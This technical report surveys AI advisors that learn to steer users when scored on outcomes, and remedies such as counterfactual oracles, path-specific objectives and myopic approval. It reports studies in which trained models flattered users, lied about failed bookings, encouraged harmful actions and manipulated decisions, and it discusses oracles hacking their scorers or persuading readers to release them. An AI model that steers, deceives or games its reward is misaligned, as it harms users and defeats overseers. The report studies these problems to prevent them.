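# Counterfactual oracles, path-specific objectives and myopic approval as remedies for AI advisors that steer outcomes

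## Why outcome scoring pays an advisor to steer

An AI advisor is an AI system that can affect the world only through what it tells a user. It might forecast whether a loan will go bad, recommend a course of study or compare televisions for a buyer. The strictest kind of advisor is an oracle, which can only answer questions. Oracles have long interested AI safety researchers because they make predictions without pursuing goals of their own. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) notes that oracles could therefore be safer than other designs and still be useful for many purposes.

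Developers train an advisor over many episodes, each running from a question to the reward for its answer. Within an episode, the user reads the answer and reacts to it. If the reward depends on what happens afterwards, the advisor can earn more by judging the user's situation well or by making the user's life easier to predict. Steering means changing a user's beliefs, wishes or circumstances because the change raises the advisor's reward. An advisor can learn to steer without anyone intending it, because training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, and steering sometimes does.

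This report covers three of the designs researchers have proposed to remove that incentive to steer. A counterfactual oracle earns reward only in episodes where nobody sees its answer. A path-specific objective excludes influence over the user from what the advisor maximizes. Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA, trains the advisor on an overseer's present judgement of its advice instead of on later results. Each design gives up some use of real results, which are the most direct evidence of whether advice was good.

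### The case for scoring advice on outcomes

Companies commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's outputs and training makes the highly rated kinds of output more likely. People tend to rate advice before they see its results. A shopper who has just heard that a television has the resolution she wants can rate the conversation, but she has not yet used the television. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that her rating depends on how she expects the purchase to turn out, and that the advisor's words shape this expectation. Training on such ratings therefore favours advice that makes people too optimistic.

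They tested the idea in three simulated settings: a shop, restaurant recommendations and course advising. In each conversation, only the chatbot could see a table listing the price and eight features of each of three options. The chatbots were two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, while a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and gave the ratings. The customer's utility was 0 if she bought nothing, −1 if her purchase didn't meet her requirement, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price she paid. When she gave her rating at the end of the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell, dropping below zero in the shop. One chatbot trained this way told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

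Liang and colleagues then had the evaluator give a rating only after seeing a model's simulation of what followed from the customer's decision. Utility now rose together with satisfaction. The team also ran the shopping task with 200 people. Half talked to a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and half to one trained with simulated hindsight. Straight after the conversation, the two groups were about equally satisfied, with average ratings of 3.74 and 3.69 respectively on a five-point scale. Once buyers learned whether the item met their requirement, the average rating fell to 2.65 for the immediate-rating chatbot and was 3.71 for the hindsight chatbot. Average utility was −0.16 for the immediate-rating chatbot and 0.43 for the hindsight chatbot. The regret rate, measured by buyers' decisions to return the item, was 0.64 for the first and 0.23 for the second.

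These large differences make a good case for waiting until the results are in. But the method depends on the chatbot being unable to change the facts that determine the outcome. In the shop, the chatbot can influence which television the customer picks, but not whether that television has 8K resolution, because the simulator fixes the facts independently of what the chatbot says. Liang and colleagues rely on this independence, which means that even if the simulator is wrong about the world, the chatbot gains nothing by distorting it. The condition fails when the outcome is something the user herself does.

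Training forecasting systems on real outcomes has become ordinary practice. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes recent work that trains forecasting agents on realized events and market outcomes, but notes that such rewards arrive late and that a lucky guess receives the same reward as a well-founded forecast. *Future-as-Label* (2026) favors outcomes because a resolved event adds new evidence, whereas a language model acting as judge only re-reads the information the forecaster already had, with biases of its own. The events in that training set had already happened, so no forecast could affect them, but the forecasts of an advisor with live users could affect the events it is scored on. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* reports a broader version of this view from the reinforcement-learning researchers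 David Silver and Richard Sutton, who would keep human feedback only where it reflects an action's consequences, such as how a cake tastes.

### An advisor, a user and her job

Suppose a user who has other job offers asks an advisor whether she will still hold her present job in a year. The advisor states a probability that she will stay. A year later, its developer scores the forecast by squared error, which is the square of the difference between that probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if she stayed and 0 if she left, and a lower score is better.

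Suppose she stays with probability 0.6 after a plain forecast. The advisor's best forecast is then 0.6, and its average loss is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Now suppose the advisor first talks her out of the other offers by dwelling on the risks of a new employer and not mentioning the higher pay, so that she stays with probability 0.95. Forecasting 0.95 then gives an average loss of 0.0475, about a fifth as much.

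Steering therefore lowers the advisor's average loss, and the forecast that goes with it is perfectly accurate. The loss contains no term for what the user gave up. It also doesn't favour staying over leaving. If the advisor had pushed her out of the job, so that she stayed with probability 0.05, the average loss would have been the same 0.0475.

An honest advisor can also lower its loss by learning to distinguish users who will stay from users who will leave. If many users stay with probability 0.6 on average, a perfectly honest advisor's average loss is 0.24 minus the variance of the probabilities it assigns. To reach 0.0475 through forecasting skill alone, it would have to account for about 80 percent of the variation in who stays and who leaves. Few forecasters of human affairs come close to that, and talking someone out of an offer may be much easier.

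### Scoring rules when the forecast changes the outcome

Squared error is a standard choice because it is a proper scoring rule. A rule for rewarding forecasts is proper if the forecaster gets the highest reward on average by reporting its true belief, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. The logarithmic score, which rewards the forecaster with the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, is also proper, and developers first train large language models on essentially this objective.

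The proviso matters a great deal. If an event has true probability q and the forecaster reports p, the average squared error works out as

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term measures the forecast's inaccuracy. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and it is largest at q = ½. An honest forecast brings the first term to zero, which is the most a forecaster can do unless it can affect q. If it can, it can also reduce the second term by moving q away from ½. In the job example the advisor was accurate both times, so the whole gain from steering came from the second term.

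A performative prediction changes the probability of what it predicts. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of automated credit scoring, where customers alter their finances to suit the model and the model then stops working. A prediction can also make itself true, as when a forecast of trouble at a bank leads depositors to withdraw their money. Oesterheld and colleagues write f(p) for the probability of the event once people have heard the prediction p. A prediction is a fixed point if f(p) = p, meaning that it is correct after people have reacted to it. Oesterheld and colleagues treat fixed points as the standard of honesty, since a reader can rely on such a prediction when making a decision.

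A fixed point may not exist. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes policy makers who impose social distancing exactly when a forecast puts the chance of many Covid-19 cases above one half. A high forecast then prevents the cases and a low one lets them happen, so every forecast is wrong. But if f is continuous, there is at least one fixed point, and there may be several.

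Oesterheld and colleagues give an example with several. A newspaper's AI forecasts whether a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run after a forecast p is

f(p) = p − (3/2)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

which has fixed points at 10, 60 and 90 percent. A forecast of 10 percent calms readers enough that the true chance is 10 percent, and a forecast of 90 percent frightens them enough that it is 90. Putting this function into the formula for squared error gives the following losses.

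| Forecast of a run | True chance once readers have seen it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Forecasts of 10 and 90 percent are both exactly right, and both lose 0.09, so scoring for accuracy doesn't favor a bank that will probably survive over one that will probably fail. The forecast with the lowest loss is that a run is certain. That forecast makes the bank very likely to fail, and it is slightly inaccurate, since the real chance of a run is then 94.6 percent. It still scores best because it makes the outcome more predictable, which more than offsets the inaccuracy.

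The same trade appears in much milder cases. With squared error and two outcomes, any best report p strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½), where f(p) is the true probability once p is reported and f′(p) is the rate at which it changes with p. The left side is the forecast's error, which is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or the report is exactly one half. Suppose the advisor influences the user with the job offers only through the forecast itself, and she gives it a little weight. Told 0.6, she stays with probability 0.6, and each further 10 points in the forecast raise her chance of staying by 2.5 points. The honest forecast, 0.6, has an expected loss of 0.24. The best-scoring forecast is 0.65. It exaggerates her chance of staying, which rises only to 0.6125, but its expected loss is slightly lower, at 0.2388.

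Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where another report scores better than the only fixed point, even though the world dampens the forecast's influence. They also prove that if the function f is drawn at random from any reasonably smooth distribution, there is zero probability that a best report between the extremes is also a fixed point.

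The size of the errors depends on how strongly people react to the forecast. In simulations with yes-or-no events, the worst-case error grew in proportion to the forecaster's influence until each one-point change in the forecast moved the true probability by half a point. When it moved the probability by a fifth of a point, the worst-case error was 10 percentage points. Oesterheld and colleagues also generated 1,000 random worlds with five possible outcomes, and 948 of the runs finished within the time limit. The straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities, each treated as a list of numbers, averaged 0.100, with a median of 0.076. They conclude that errors above 5 to 10 percent are common in this setting, which they rightly call a toy one. The simulations used only linear functions to relate forecasts to true probabilities, and nobody knows what that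 function looks like for real users.

For yes-or-no events, a better scoring rule can help. If we know a limit on how strongly the forecast can move the outcome, we can choose a proper scoring rule whose best reports are as close as we like to a fixed point. But under every such rule, the stakes vary enormously from one probability to another. In an example from the paper, a human expert might stand to gain millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds but only a few cents for accuracy near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee that the best reports are this close to a fixed point. And when there are several fixed points, even a specially built rule favours one of the extreme ones, so the forecaster still has a stake in which outcome occurs.

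Boeken and colleagues tried to solve this problem with conditional forecasts, which give a separate probability for each way people might respond. The job advisor would state one probability that the user keeps her job if she pursues the other offers and another if she turns them down. If the advice affects the outcome only through that choice, each probability has a fixed true value, so a correct forecast exists again. But ordinary proper scoring rules do not, in general, reward that forecast, because the advisor still scores better when the user makes the more predictable choice, and a slanted pair of forecasts can lead her to make it.

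Boeken and colleagues identify two repairs. One ties the forecaster's score to the utility of the person who decides. This requires a measure of that utility, and an advisor able to change what the user wants might change the measure too. The other repair scores only the gap between the forecast and the true probability, leaving out the term for unpredictability. Under this rule, accurate forecasts of 0.6 and 0.95 in the job example both receive no penalty, so steering no longer improves the score, but honest advice scores no better than steering. The rule is also hard to apply, because an unbiased estimate of the squared gap for a yes-or-no event needs at least two independent draws from the same distribution, and the user lives through her year only once. Citing earlier work, Boeken and colleagues also stress that a forecast can be correct even when the outcome is undesirable, as in the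 example of the failing bank.

### Finding the incentive in a diagram

The formulas above suit advisors that output probabilities, but many advisors output paragraphs and are rewarded for clicks, ratings or sales. For these, researchers use a more general tool called a causal influence diagram, which is a graph of an agent's decisions, its rewards and the variables that connect them, with an arrow wherever one thing directly affects another. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to work out which variables a system gains by changing. In one example, a recommender chooses posts for a user and is rewarded for clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and through the user's opinions, and strongly emotional posts may make the user's later clicks easier to predict.

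An instrumental control incentive is an agent's incentive to change a variable because doing so raises its reward. Formally, the incentive is present if, for every policy that maximizes the reward, switching to some different decision would change the expected reward when the switch can affect the reward only through that variable.

In the job example, the variable is the user's view of the other offers. Under the best policy, the advisor talks her out of them and forecasts a 0.95 probability that she stays. If the forecast remained at 0.95 but her view of the offers were what it would have been after plain advice, she would stay with probability 0.6. The average loss would rise from 0.0475 to 0.3625, so the advisor's score depends heavily on having changed her mind.

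Everitt and colleagues prove that such an incentive can arise for a variable exactly when the graph has a directed path from the decision to the reward through that variable. Here the path runs from the advice to her view of the offers, then to whether she stays, then to the score. Her employer's finances are not on such a path, because they affect the score but the advice cannot affect them. Her mood that evening is not on one either if it doesn't affect whether she stays. The advice may well change her mood, but only as a side effect.

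This distinction between means and side effects separates steering from ordinary influence, since all useful advice changes what people believe. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) use it to define intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. An agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent once that action was guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would have left the garage alone if he were certain to get the money anyway, so he intended to collect it. He would still have burned the garage if the car were certain to burn anyway, so its loss was a side effect. By the same reasoning, the advisor intends the user's loss of interest in the other offers, because a plain forecast would score just as well as persuasion if she were certain to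 lose interest anyway. Ward and colleagues prove that intention in this sense has the same graphical test as the control incentive.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams have limits. Drawing one requires knowing the causal relationships, and relationships that change over time are hard to represent. A path also shows only that an incentive is possible. The incentive's strength depends on numbers that the graph leaves out, so a developer who finds a path from advice to opinion to reward still has to work out how far the advice can move the opinion.

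### Evidence from language models

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training can lead a model to act on an incentive to steer users. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The conversations covered therapy-like talk, help with bookings, political questions and advice on risky actions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the therapy conversations, the model came to encourage drug use or violence when the user seemed to want encouragement. In the booking conversations, it reported success even though the booking tool always failed.

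The advice conversations come closest to outcome scoring. A user unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, asked for advice and then acted. The later ratings depended partly on how the action felt. The experimenters had arranged for the harmful action to feel good, which they admit is unrealistic. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks and greatly raised the share of users who went ahead.

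Williams and colleagues also varied the share of therapy users who would reward harmful replies. Even when only 2 percent would, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and behave properly with everybody else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity then showed no difference from the original model. Safety data did little to stop the behaviour, even when it made up as much as three quarters of the training mix. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about its failures but began to steer users by talking them out of the trip. The filter was worse at catching this steering than at catching lies.

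The users in these experiments were also language models. The assistants were much less capable than current ones, although larger models of the period, up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. Most conversations lasted one or two turns. Training over as many as ten turns became unstable and did not markedly increase harmful behaviour, so the experiments provide little evidence about steering over months.

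In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users excessively. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* reported that the update had added a reward signal based on real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and listed this among several changes that may together have caused the problem. An earlier notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) also looks to the longer term. It trains on the heart emoji that users attach to replies, partly because hearts correlate with longer-term measures such as whether users keep coming back. Longer-term rewards correct for advice that pleases at once and disappoints later, but they also extend the period over which a change in the user can increase the advisor's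 reward.

User ratings of real conversations with Anthropic's Claude suggest that later feedback is not always reliable. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations that could disempower users by distorting their picture of reality, their value judgements or their actions. These conversations received a higher share of positive ratings than the baseline. Among conversations where the harm appeared to have occurred, those that distorted value judgements or actions scored well below the baseline, which fits the idea that people recognize bad advice once they have lived with it. But those that distorted users' picture of reality still scored above the baseline. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated different replies, so the comparison cannot establish that distortion caused the approval. It does fit the worry about outcome scoring,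 since a user whose beliefs have changed judges the result by her new beliefs.

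## Scoring predictions only when nobody reads them

An AI advisor can gain reward by steering outcomes because the answer that influences the user is also the answer that gets scored. In 2017 Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a design that separates the two, called a counterfactual oracle. It answers every question but receives reward only in episodes where its answer stays hidden from everyone. People can read and use its answers from the other episodes.

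### One episode

An episode begins when someone asks the oracle a question whose answer will be known later, such as the price of a share in a week. The oracle's answer goes into sealed storage, and a random draw then determines whether erasure happens. In an erasure, no person ever sees the oracle's answer, and it goes to an automatic scorer instead.

Usually the draw comes out against erasure. The oracle then gets a reward of zero whatever its answer, and its operators end the episode by shutting it down before anyone reads the answer. If the oracle were still running and could still earn reward, it might gain from an answer that persuaded a reader to raise its score or release it from confinement.

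When erasure happens, the people who asked must do without an answer. At the end of the week, the scorer compares the share price with the stored answer and assigns the reward. No person takes part in the scoring, because seeing the answer could sway them.

The oracle must be unable to predict the draw. Every answer that people read earns zero, so if the oracle could tell that its answer was about to be read, it would have no incentive to answer truthfully. If it can't tell, it scores best by answering every question as if nobody will read the reply.

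*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes the procedure as using a biased coin to switch the system between two modes. In read mode, the answer can influence the world but the reward is always zero. In reward mode, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, but the answer cannot influence the world because nobody reads it. An ordinary forecaster has a causal path from its answer through the world to its reward, and each mode cuts that path in a different place. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) draws the same idea as two linked worlds. People read the answer in the actual world, but the reward depends only on a counterfactual world in which nobody does, so the incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies disappears from the diagram.

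### Why the best answer is an honest one

Let F be the outcome, o the oracle's answer and E the event of erasure. Let I_E equal 1 if erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where S is a scoring rule. Writing 𝔼 for an average and P(E) for the probability of erasure, the expected reward for the answer o is

𝔼[R] = P(E) × 𝔼[S(F, o) | E].

Episodes without erasure contribute nothing to this average. The operators set P(E), and it is the same for every answer, so it has no bearing on which answer is best. If S is minus the squared error, the oracle should choose o to minimize

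𝔼[(F − o)² | E] = (o − 𝔼[F | E])² + Var(F | E).

An ordinary advisor can improve its score by making the outcome more predictable, which shrinks the second term. With a counterfactual oracle, a hidden answer has no effect on F, so Var(F | E) does not depend on the answer. The oracle can therefore improve only the first term, the forecast's inaccuracy, which is zero when o = 𝔼[F | E]. Its best answer is the average outcome in a world where nobody reads the answer.

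Suppose the advisor's message to the user with the job offers is erased before she reads it in one episode out of ten, and she stays in her job with probability 0.6 if she hears nothing from the advisor. A forecast of 0.6 has an average loss of 0.24 in the erased episodes and no loss in the others, or 0.024 per episode. If the advisor instead forecasts 0.95 and adds warnings about new employers, the warnings would persuade her to stay when she reads them, but those episodes aren't scored. In the erased episodes she still stays with probability 0.6, so the average loss rises to 0.3625, or about 0.036 per episode, and steering makes the advisor's score worse.

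Squared error is one member of a family of suitable scoring rules. Take any function g whose graph bends upward everywhere, with slope g′, and define

S_g(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) g′(o).

If F has the average m, the expected score is g(o) + (m − o) g′(o), which is the height at m of the tangent to the graph of g at o. A graph that bends upward lies above each of its tangents except at the point of contact, so the expected score is highest when o = m. Choosing g(x) = x² gives the score F² − (F − o)², which is the squared error subtracted from F², a term that a hidden answer cannot affect. Other choices of g make accuracy count for more in some ranges than in others. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that every strictly proper scoring rule can reward a false report when forecasts influence outcomes. Under erasure, every such rule rewards an honest report, because the outcome no longer depends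 on the forecast.

The oracle can also answer several questions in one episode. It gives answers o₁, …, oₙ about outcomes F₁, …, Fₙ, and its reward is I_E times the sum of the separate scores. Its best answer to each question is that outcome's average given erasure. The outcomes may be different facts about the same event, such as whether the user stays and what she earns. A single draw must hide all the answers together. If people read the answer about her pay while the answer about her staying was hidden, the oracle could use the pay answer to influence whether she stays, which decides its score on the hidden answer.

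### Twenty-six fictional companies

Armstrong and O'Rorke tried the design on a toy problem in which a small neural network forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a published forecast, the companies earned 0, 1, 2, ..., 25. Publishing a forecast changed profits, as a good forecast might attract investors and a bad one drive them away. If a company would otherwise have earned c, it earned 0.7c + 0.6p after a published forecast of p. The network earned reward only for its hidden forecasts.

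The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero during training, but its error on published forecasts did not. For the company that earns 6 when nobody sees a forecast, the trained network forecasts 6, which is exactly right if the forecast is hidden. If the forecast is published, the profit is 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the forecast is 1.8 too low. A published forecast of 10.5 would have come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Nothing in training pushes the network towards that fixed point, because published forecasts are never scored.

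The size of the remaining error follows from the profits. A fully trained network forecasts c for each company, and publication raises the profit to 1.3c, leaving an error of 0.3c. The mean squared error over all 26 companies is

0.3² × (0² + 1² + … + 25²) / 26 = 0.09 × 212.5 ≈ 19.1.

More training cannot reduce this figure, because the network has already learned to predict correctly what a company will earn if nobody sees the forecast. A reader who takes the forecast as a prediction of what will actually happen is misreading it.

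In this toy world, ordinary training on published results would have served readers better. If the network forecast a profit of 6, the actual profit would be 7.8. If it then forecast 7.8, the profit would be 8.88. With further training, its published forecasts would approach 10.5 and become accurate. Outcome scoring is dangerous when there are several fixed points or when a forecaster can make the outcome more predictable, and neither was true of these companies. The network was also far too simple to find persuasive wording. The experiment therefore confirms what a counterfactual oracle learns to forecast, but it is little evidence of how a capable advisor would behave.

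Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to the design because the premise "I never learn this answer" is false for anyone who has just read it. If the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the forecast describes a situation the reader is not in. Heitzig would rather have an oracle predict what happens once people have read its answer. Several forecasts may hold true after being read, and an oracle free to choose among them could favour the outcome it prefers. Heitzig therefore proposes that the oracle report a set of values, fixed by a mathematical rule that leaves it no choice. The rule picks the smallest set that exactly matches the outcomes people could bring about by acting on the set or any part of it.

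In simple cases, if people's reactions rise steadily with the forecast, that set is an interval. It runs from the outcome with no information to the fixed point that repeated questioning would reach, which for the company above would be from 6 to 10.5. Heitzig's rule assumes that the oracle can estimate how people would react to every possible answer, including sets. A counterfactual oracle doesn't need that ability, and developers would still have to find a safe way to train an oracle that has it. Heitzig acknowledges that it is difficult to reward sets as forecasts using proper scoring rules.

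### A random sample of training episodes

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, pointed out that the design can be described in ordinary machine learning terms, with erasure marking an episode as a training episode. Supervised learning trains a model to match correct answers, called labels. In a counterfactual oracle, the label is the outcome, and the loss is the distance between the outcome and the oracle's answer.

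Three further features complete the match. First, the labels have to arise independently of the model's answers, so each answer stays in storage until the outcome is known, and people producing the label may see the question but not the answer. Second, training continues for as long as the system is in use so that the oracle can adapt when the world changes, although Wei Dai warns that it may perform very badly while it adapts. Third, the training episodes are a random sample from the same stream of questions that people want answered.

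In most supervised learning, the labels are already independent of the system's predictions. A developer who trains an image classifier on labelled photographs does not need erasure, because the classifier's guess cannot change what is in the photograph. The labels stop being independent when developers keep training a system on the results of its own use. A forecaster of loan defaults, for example, eventually receives data from borrowers whose loans it helped to approve or refuse. Erasure makes the labels independent again.

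Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had described the same sampling scheme under the name counterfactual oversight. *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016) records a recommended $50,000 grant for a project on it, a year before Armstrong and O'Rorke's proposal. Christiano started from the problem that nobody can closely supervise every decision a machine makes, because a person may need hours to evaluate a decision that the machine makes in a second.

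Christiano's *Human in counterfactual loop* proposes that each time the system needs feedback, it consult a person with a very small probability, such as 0.001 percent. The system always predicts what the person would say if consulted, and it acts on that prediction. Since it cannot know in advance when a consultation will happen, it has to make a good prediction every time. One person could then oversee many machines and spend hours on each of the few decisions referred to them.

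A companion essay, *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, emphasizes that any decision may become a training example, but the choice is made only after the system has decided. If the system cannot predict that choice, it cannot tell the cases it trains on from the cases where people rely on it, so good behaviour in training has to carry over to use. Christiano thought this was more than most applications need and doubted that researchers would ever require a cryptographically secure random number generator for it. The method was attractive because it adds little overhead and would still work with very powerful learners.

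Random selection alone does not prevent steering. Suppose a system recommends actions, and a person reads and rates a random sample of its recommendations. The training cases would be representative of the rest, but the system would still score higher by persuading the rater. In the version Wei Dai identifies with the counterfactual oracle, the system predicts what a person would say, and that person must form the judgement without seeing the prediction. This independent judgement protects against steering, and random selection makes what the oracle learned from hidden answers apply to the answers people read.

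Medical statisticians have proposed a similar arrangement. Doctors use risk scores to decide which patients to treat, and successful treatment prevents the outcomes that the scores predicted. A model retrained on those patients therefore underestimates their risk. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) proposes withholding the score from some patients and training the updated model on them. Using patients who received a score but no treatment would not be enough, so the health service has to create the holdout group deliberately. These patients correspond to the erased episodes of a counterfactual oracle. The statisticians are correcting biased data rather than preventing a model from strategically exploiting its influence, but withholding predictions from the cases used for training solves both problems.

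Several researchers have asked whether anyone needs to hide answers, or whether a predictor could make its predictions as if nobody would read them. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, designs an oracle that plans its answers in an internal model where people always see a blank screen, although in reality they see every answer. But the data the system learns from never includes blank screens. Holtman describes Armstrong and O'Rorke's real erasures as a form of exploration that supplies this missing data. A more capable system might instead learn from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, since that answer would reveal as little about the current question as a blank screen.

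In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) adopt the imagined version for "Scientist AI", a proposed system that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals in it. A user would ask for the probability of an event assuming that the answer has no influence, for example because someone deletes it at once. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that if this assumption contradicts everything in the training data, the probability is undefined and any answer could seem valid. As a safeguard, they propose that a second copy of the system judge whether revealing the first copy's answer might cause harm, without changing that answer.

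Real erasures avoid the undefined probability because the hidden episodes actually happen and the predictor can learn from them. Christiano gives the same reason for consulting the human overseer occasionally instead of never. Each consultation is a concrete experiment whose result the system can predict.

The predictor does not need a reward function, either. In response to a question from Christiano, Armstrong (2019) describes a system that only predicts the next item in a sequence of observations (*Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*). A special symbol enters the sequence whenever erasure happens, and the system predicts what would follow that symbol. Before reading the answer, the operators can also ask for a prediction without the symbol and compare the two. A large gap suggests that publishing the answer could change the outcome considerably.

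### Two conditions

The derivation assumed a scorer that the oracle cannot manipulate. Erasure hides the answer from people, but the scorer still has to process it. If some unusual answer could make the scorer record a perfect result, that answer would maximize the reward, and the derivation would no longer show that honesty is optimal. The condition is harder to meet as answers get longer, because a program that subtracts one number from another has very few flaws to exploit, while a language model that grades an essay has many more.

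In the discussion of Wei Dai's post, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner objected that the loss is computed by a physical machine that is not causally isolated from the oracle. Even if that machine is hard to hack, the developers are still running a system that looks for ways to hack it. Wei Dai replied that a simple distance measure and a stored answer should make the risk much smaller than it is when people produce labels after seeing the answer. But he came to think that training alone might not determine which goal a model has, because a model whose goal is to match the true outcome and one whose goal is a low recorded loss behave identically until one of them finds a way to tamper with the record.

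The second condition is that the oracle's objective covers only the current episode. An answer that people read earns no reward in that episode, but it could change which questions they ask later or who controls the scorer. An oracle that also maximized future rewards could therefore use its published answers to steer outcomes without losing any current reward. Armstrong and O'Rorke's design ends each episode before people read the answer and gives the oracle an objective that excludes anything later.

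Whether training produces such a short-sighted oracle depends on the learning algorithm. One participant in the discussion imagined an algorithm that leaves a model unchanged after each success and randomizes its parameters after each failure. Over a long enough run, the surviving models would be those whose behaviour also secures success in later episodes. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss in the current episode, so it doesn't directly select for doing worse now in order to do better later. Christiano added that most algorithms in common use are known to converge, at least roughly, on optimizing reward within the episode. Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, was less reassured, because a model that optimizes beyond the episode might be simpler and easier for training to find, even though nothing rewards it for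 doing so.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rorke also proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, for questions where reading the answer doesn't change whether it is correct. For example, an engineer might ask which of eight parts caused a breakdown and then test the part the oracle names. Hiding the answer would gain nothing, since the cause lies in the past. An oracle that wrote its own answer could still manipulate the engineer, so this one can only choose from a list of permitted answers too short to carry a manipulative message. Three bits are enough to pick one part out of eight. For a larger problem, the operators can ask a series of small questions and verify each answer before asking the next.

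A later simulation by Armstrong shows how a short list of allowed answers limits the damage when the answer does affect the outcome. An oracle had to predict a number, and its published prediction influenced that number. Predictions in a narrow range around 2.5 stood for answers that hack the set-up and get a perfect score. An oracle that could choose among 101 values from −5 to 5 found the hack and then gave only that answer. An oracle limited to the 11 whole numbers in that range could not give that answer. In about half of 1,000 runs it settled on −2, a fixed point where the published prediction matched the expected outcome. In the rest it settled on −3, where the prediction was off by one but the outcome was perfectly predictable. Both predictions had the same average loss, so the short list excluded the hack but gave the oracle no reason to prefer an honest forecast over a slightly wrong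 one that made the outcome more predictable.

In the same simulated world, a counterfactual oracle with one answer in ten erased settled on predicting 1, the correct average when no prediction reached the world. Predicting 2.5 could not improve its score, because the hack works only when the prediction is published, and the oracle was scored only on erased answers. When its prediction of 1 was published, the number that followed averaged 2.

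## What hidden scoring costs the user

A counterfactual oracle learns only from answers that nobody reads. This keeps it honest, but users never receive some of its answers and cannot ask it some questions.

### Questions that a program can check

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) limits the oracle to questions that its operators can specify fully in advance, because an automatic process scores the hidden answers. In the paper's example, a doctor asks whether a treatment will work. The answer is useful only if someone also gives the treatment when the answer is hidden, because otherwise the scorer has no result to compare with the forecast.

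Who gets the treatment also affects the forecast. Suppose that doctors who don't see the oracle's forecast give the treatment only to people who are already very ill. The oracle then learns how very ill people respond. Unless its inputs include how ill each person is, a healthier patient will get a forecast that is too pessimistic.

The user with the job offers can ask whether she will still hold her job in a year, because payroll records will show the answer. She can't usefully ask whether leaving would be a mistake unless the developer first defines "mistake" in terms a program can measure, such as her pay. She also can't talk the decision over as she would with a chatbot. Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), an announcement offering prizes for good questions to put to an oracle, lists the loss of long clarifying discussions among the drawbacks of making the oracle safe.

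Armstrong and O'Rorke conclude that nobody may put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, so the user has to manage without an answer from either one. If she could ask another oracle, the first might foresee this and predict what she would do after reading the second one's answer. Its forecast would then no longer describe a world without oracle advice.

### One answer lost for each example gained

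If each answer is erased with probability e, N consultations produce eN training examples on average. Suppose the job advisor handles 1,000 consultations a day, erases 1 percent of its answers and waits a year for each outcome. Ten users a day get no answer, and the advisor gains 3,650 examples a year. In its first year it has no outcomes to learn from. By the end of the second it has given users more than 720,000 answers and has 3,650 outcomes to train on. An advisor scored on every outcome would have 365,000, which the counterfactual oracle would need 100 years of erasures to collect.

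A sample of 3,650 examples is plenty for estimating broad averages. If 60 percent of users stay in their jobs, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.8 percentage points. But a forecast for one user depends on data about people like her. If one user in a hundred works in her field, the sample contains about 37 of them, and the standard error for that group is about 8 points.

Raising the erasure rate to 10 percent would give the advisor 36,500 examples a year and leave 100 users a day without an answer. Whatever the rate, each example requires withholding one answer. A higher rate also wouldn't shorten the delay. The newest example would still come from a question asked a year ago, so the advisor would be slow to learn that the job market has changed.

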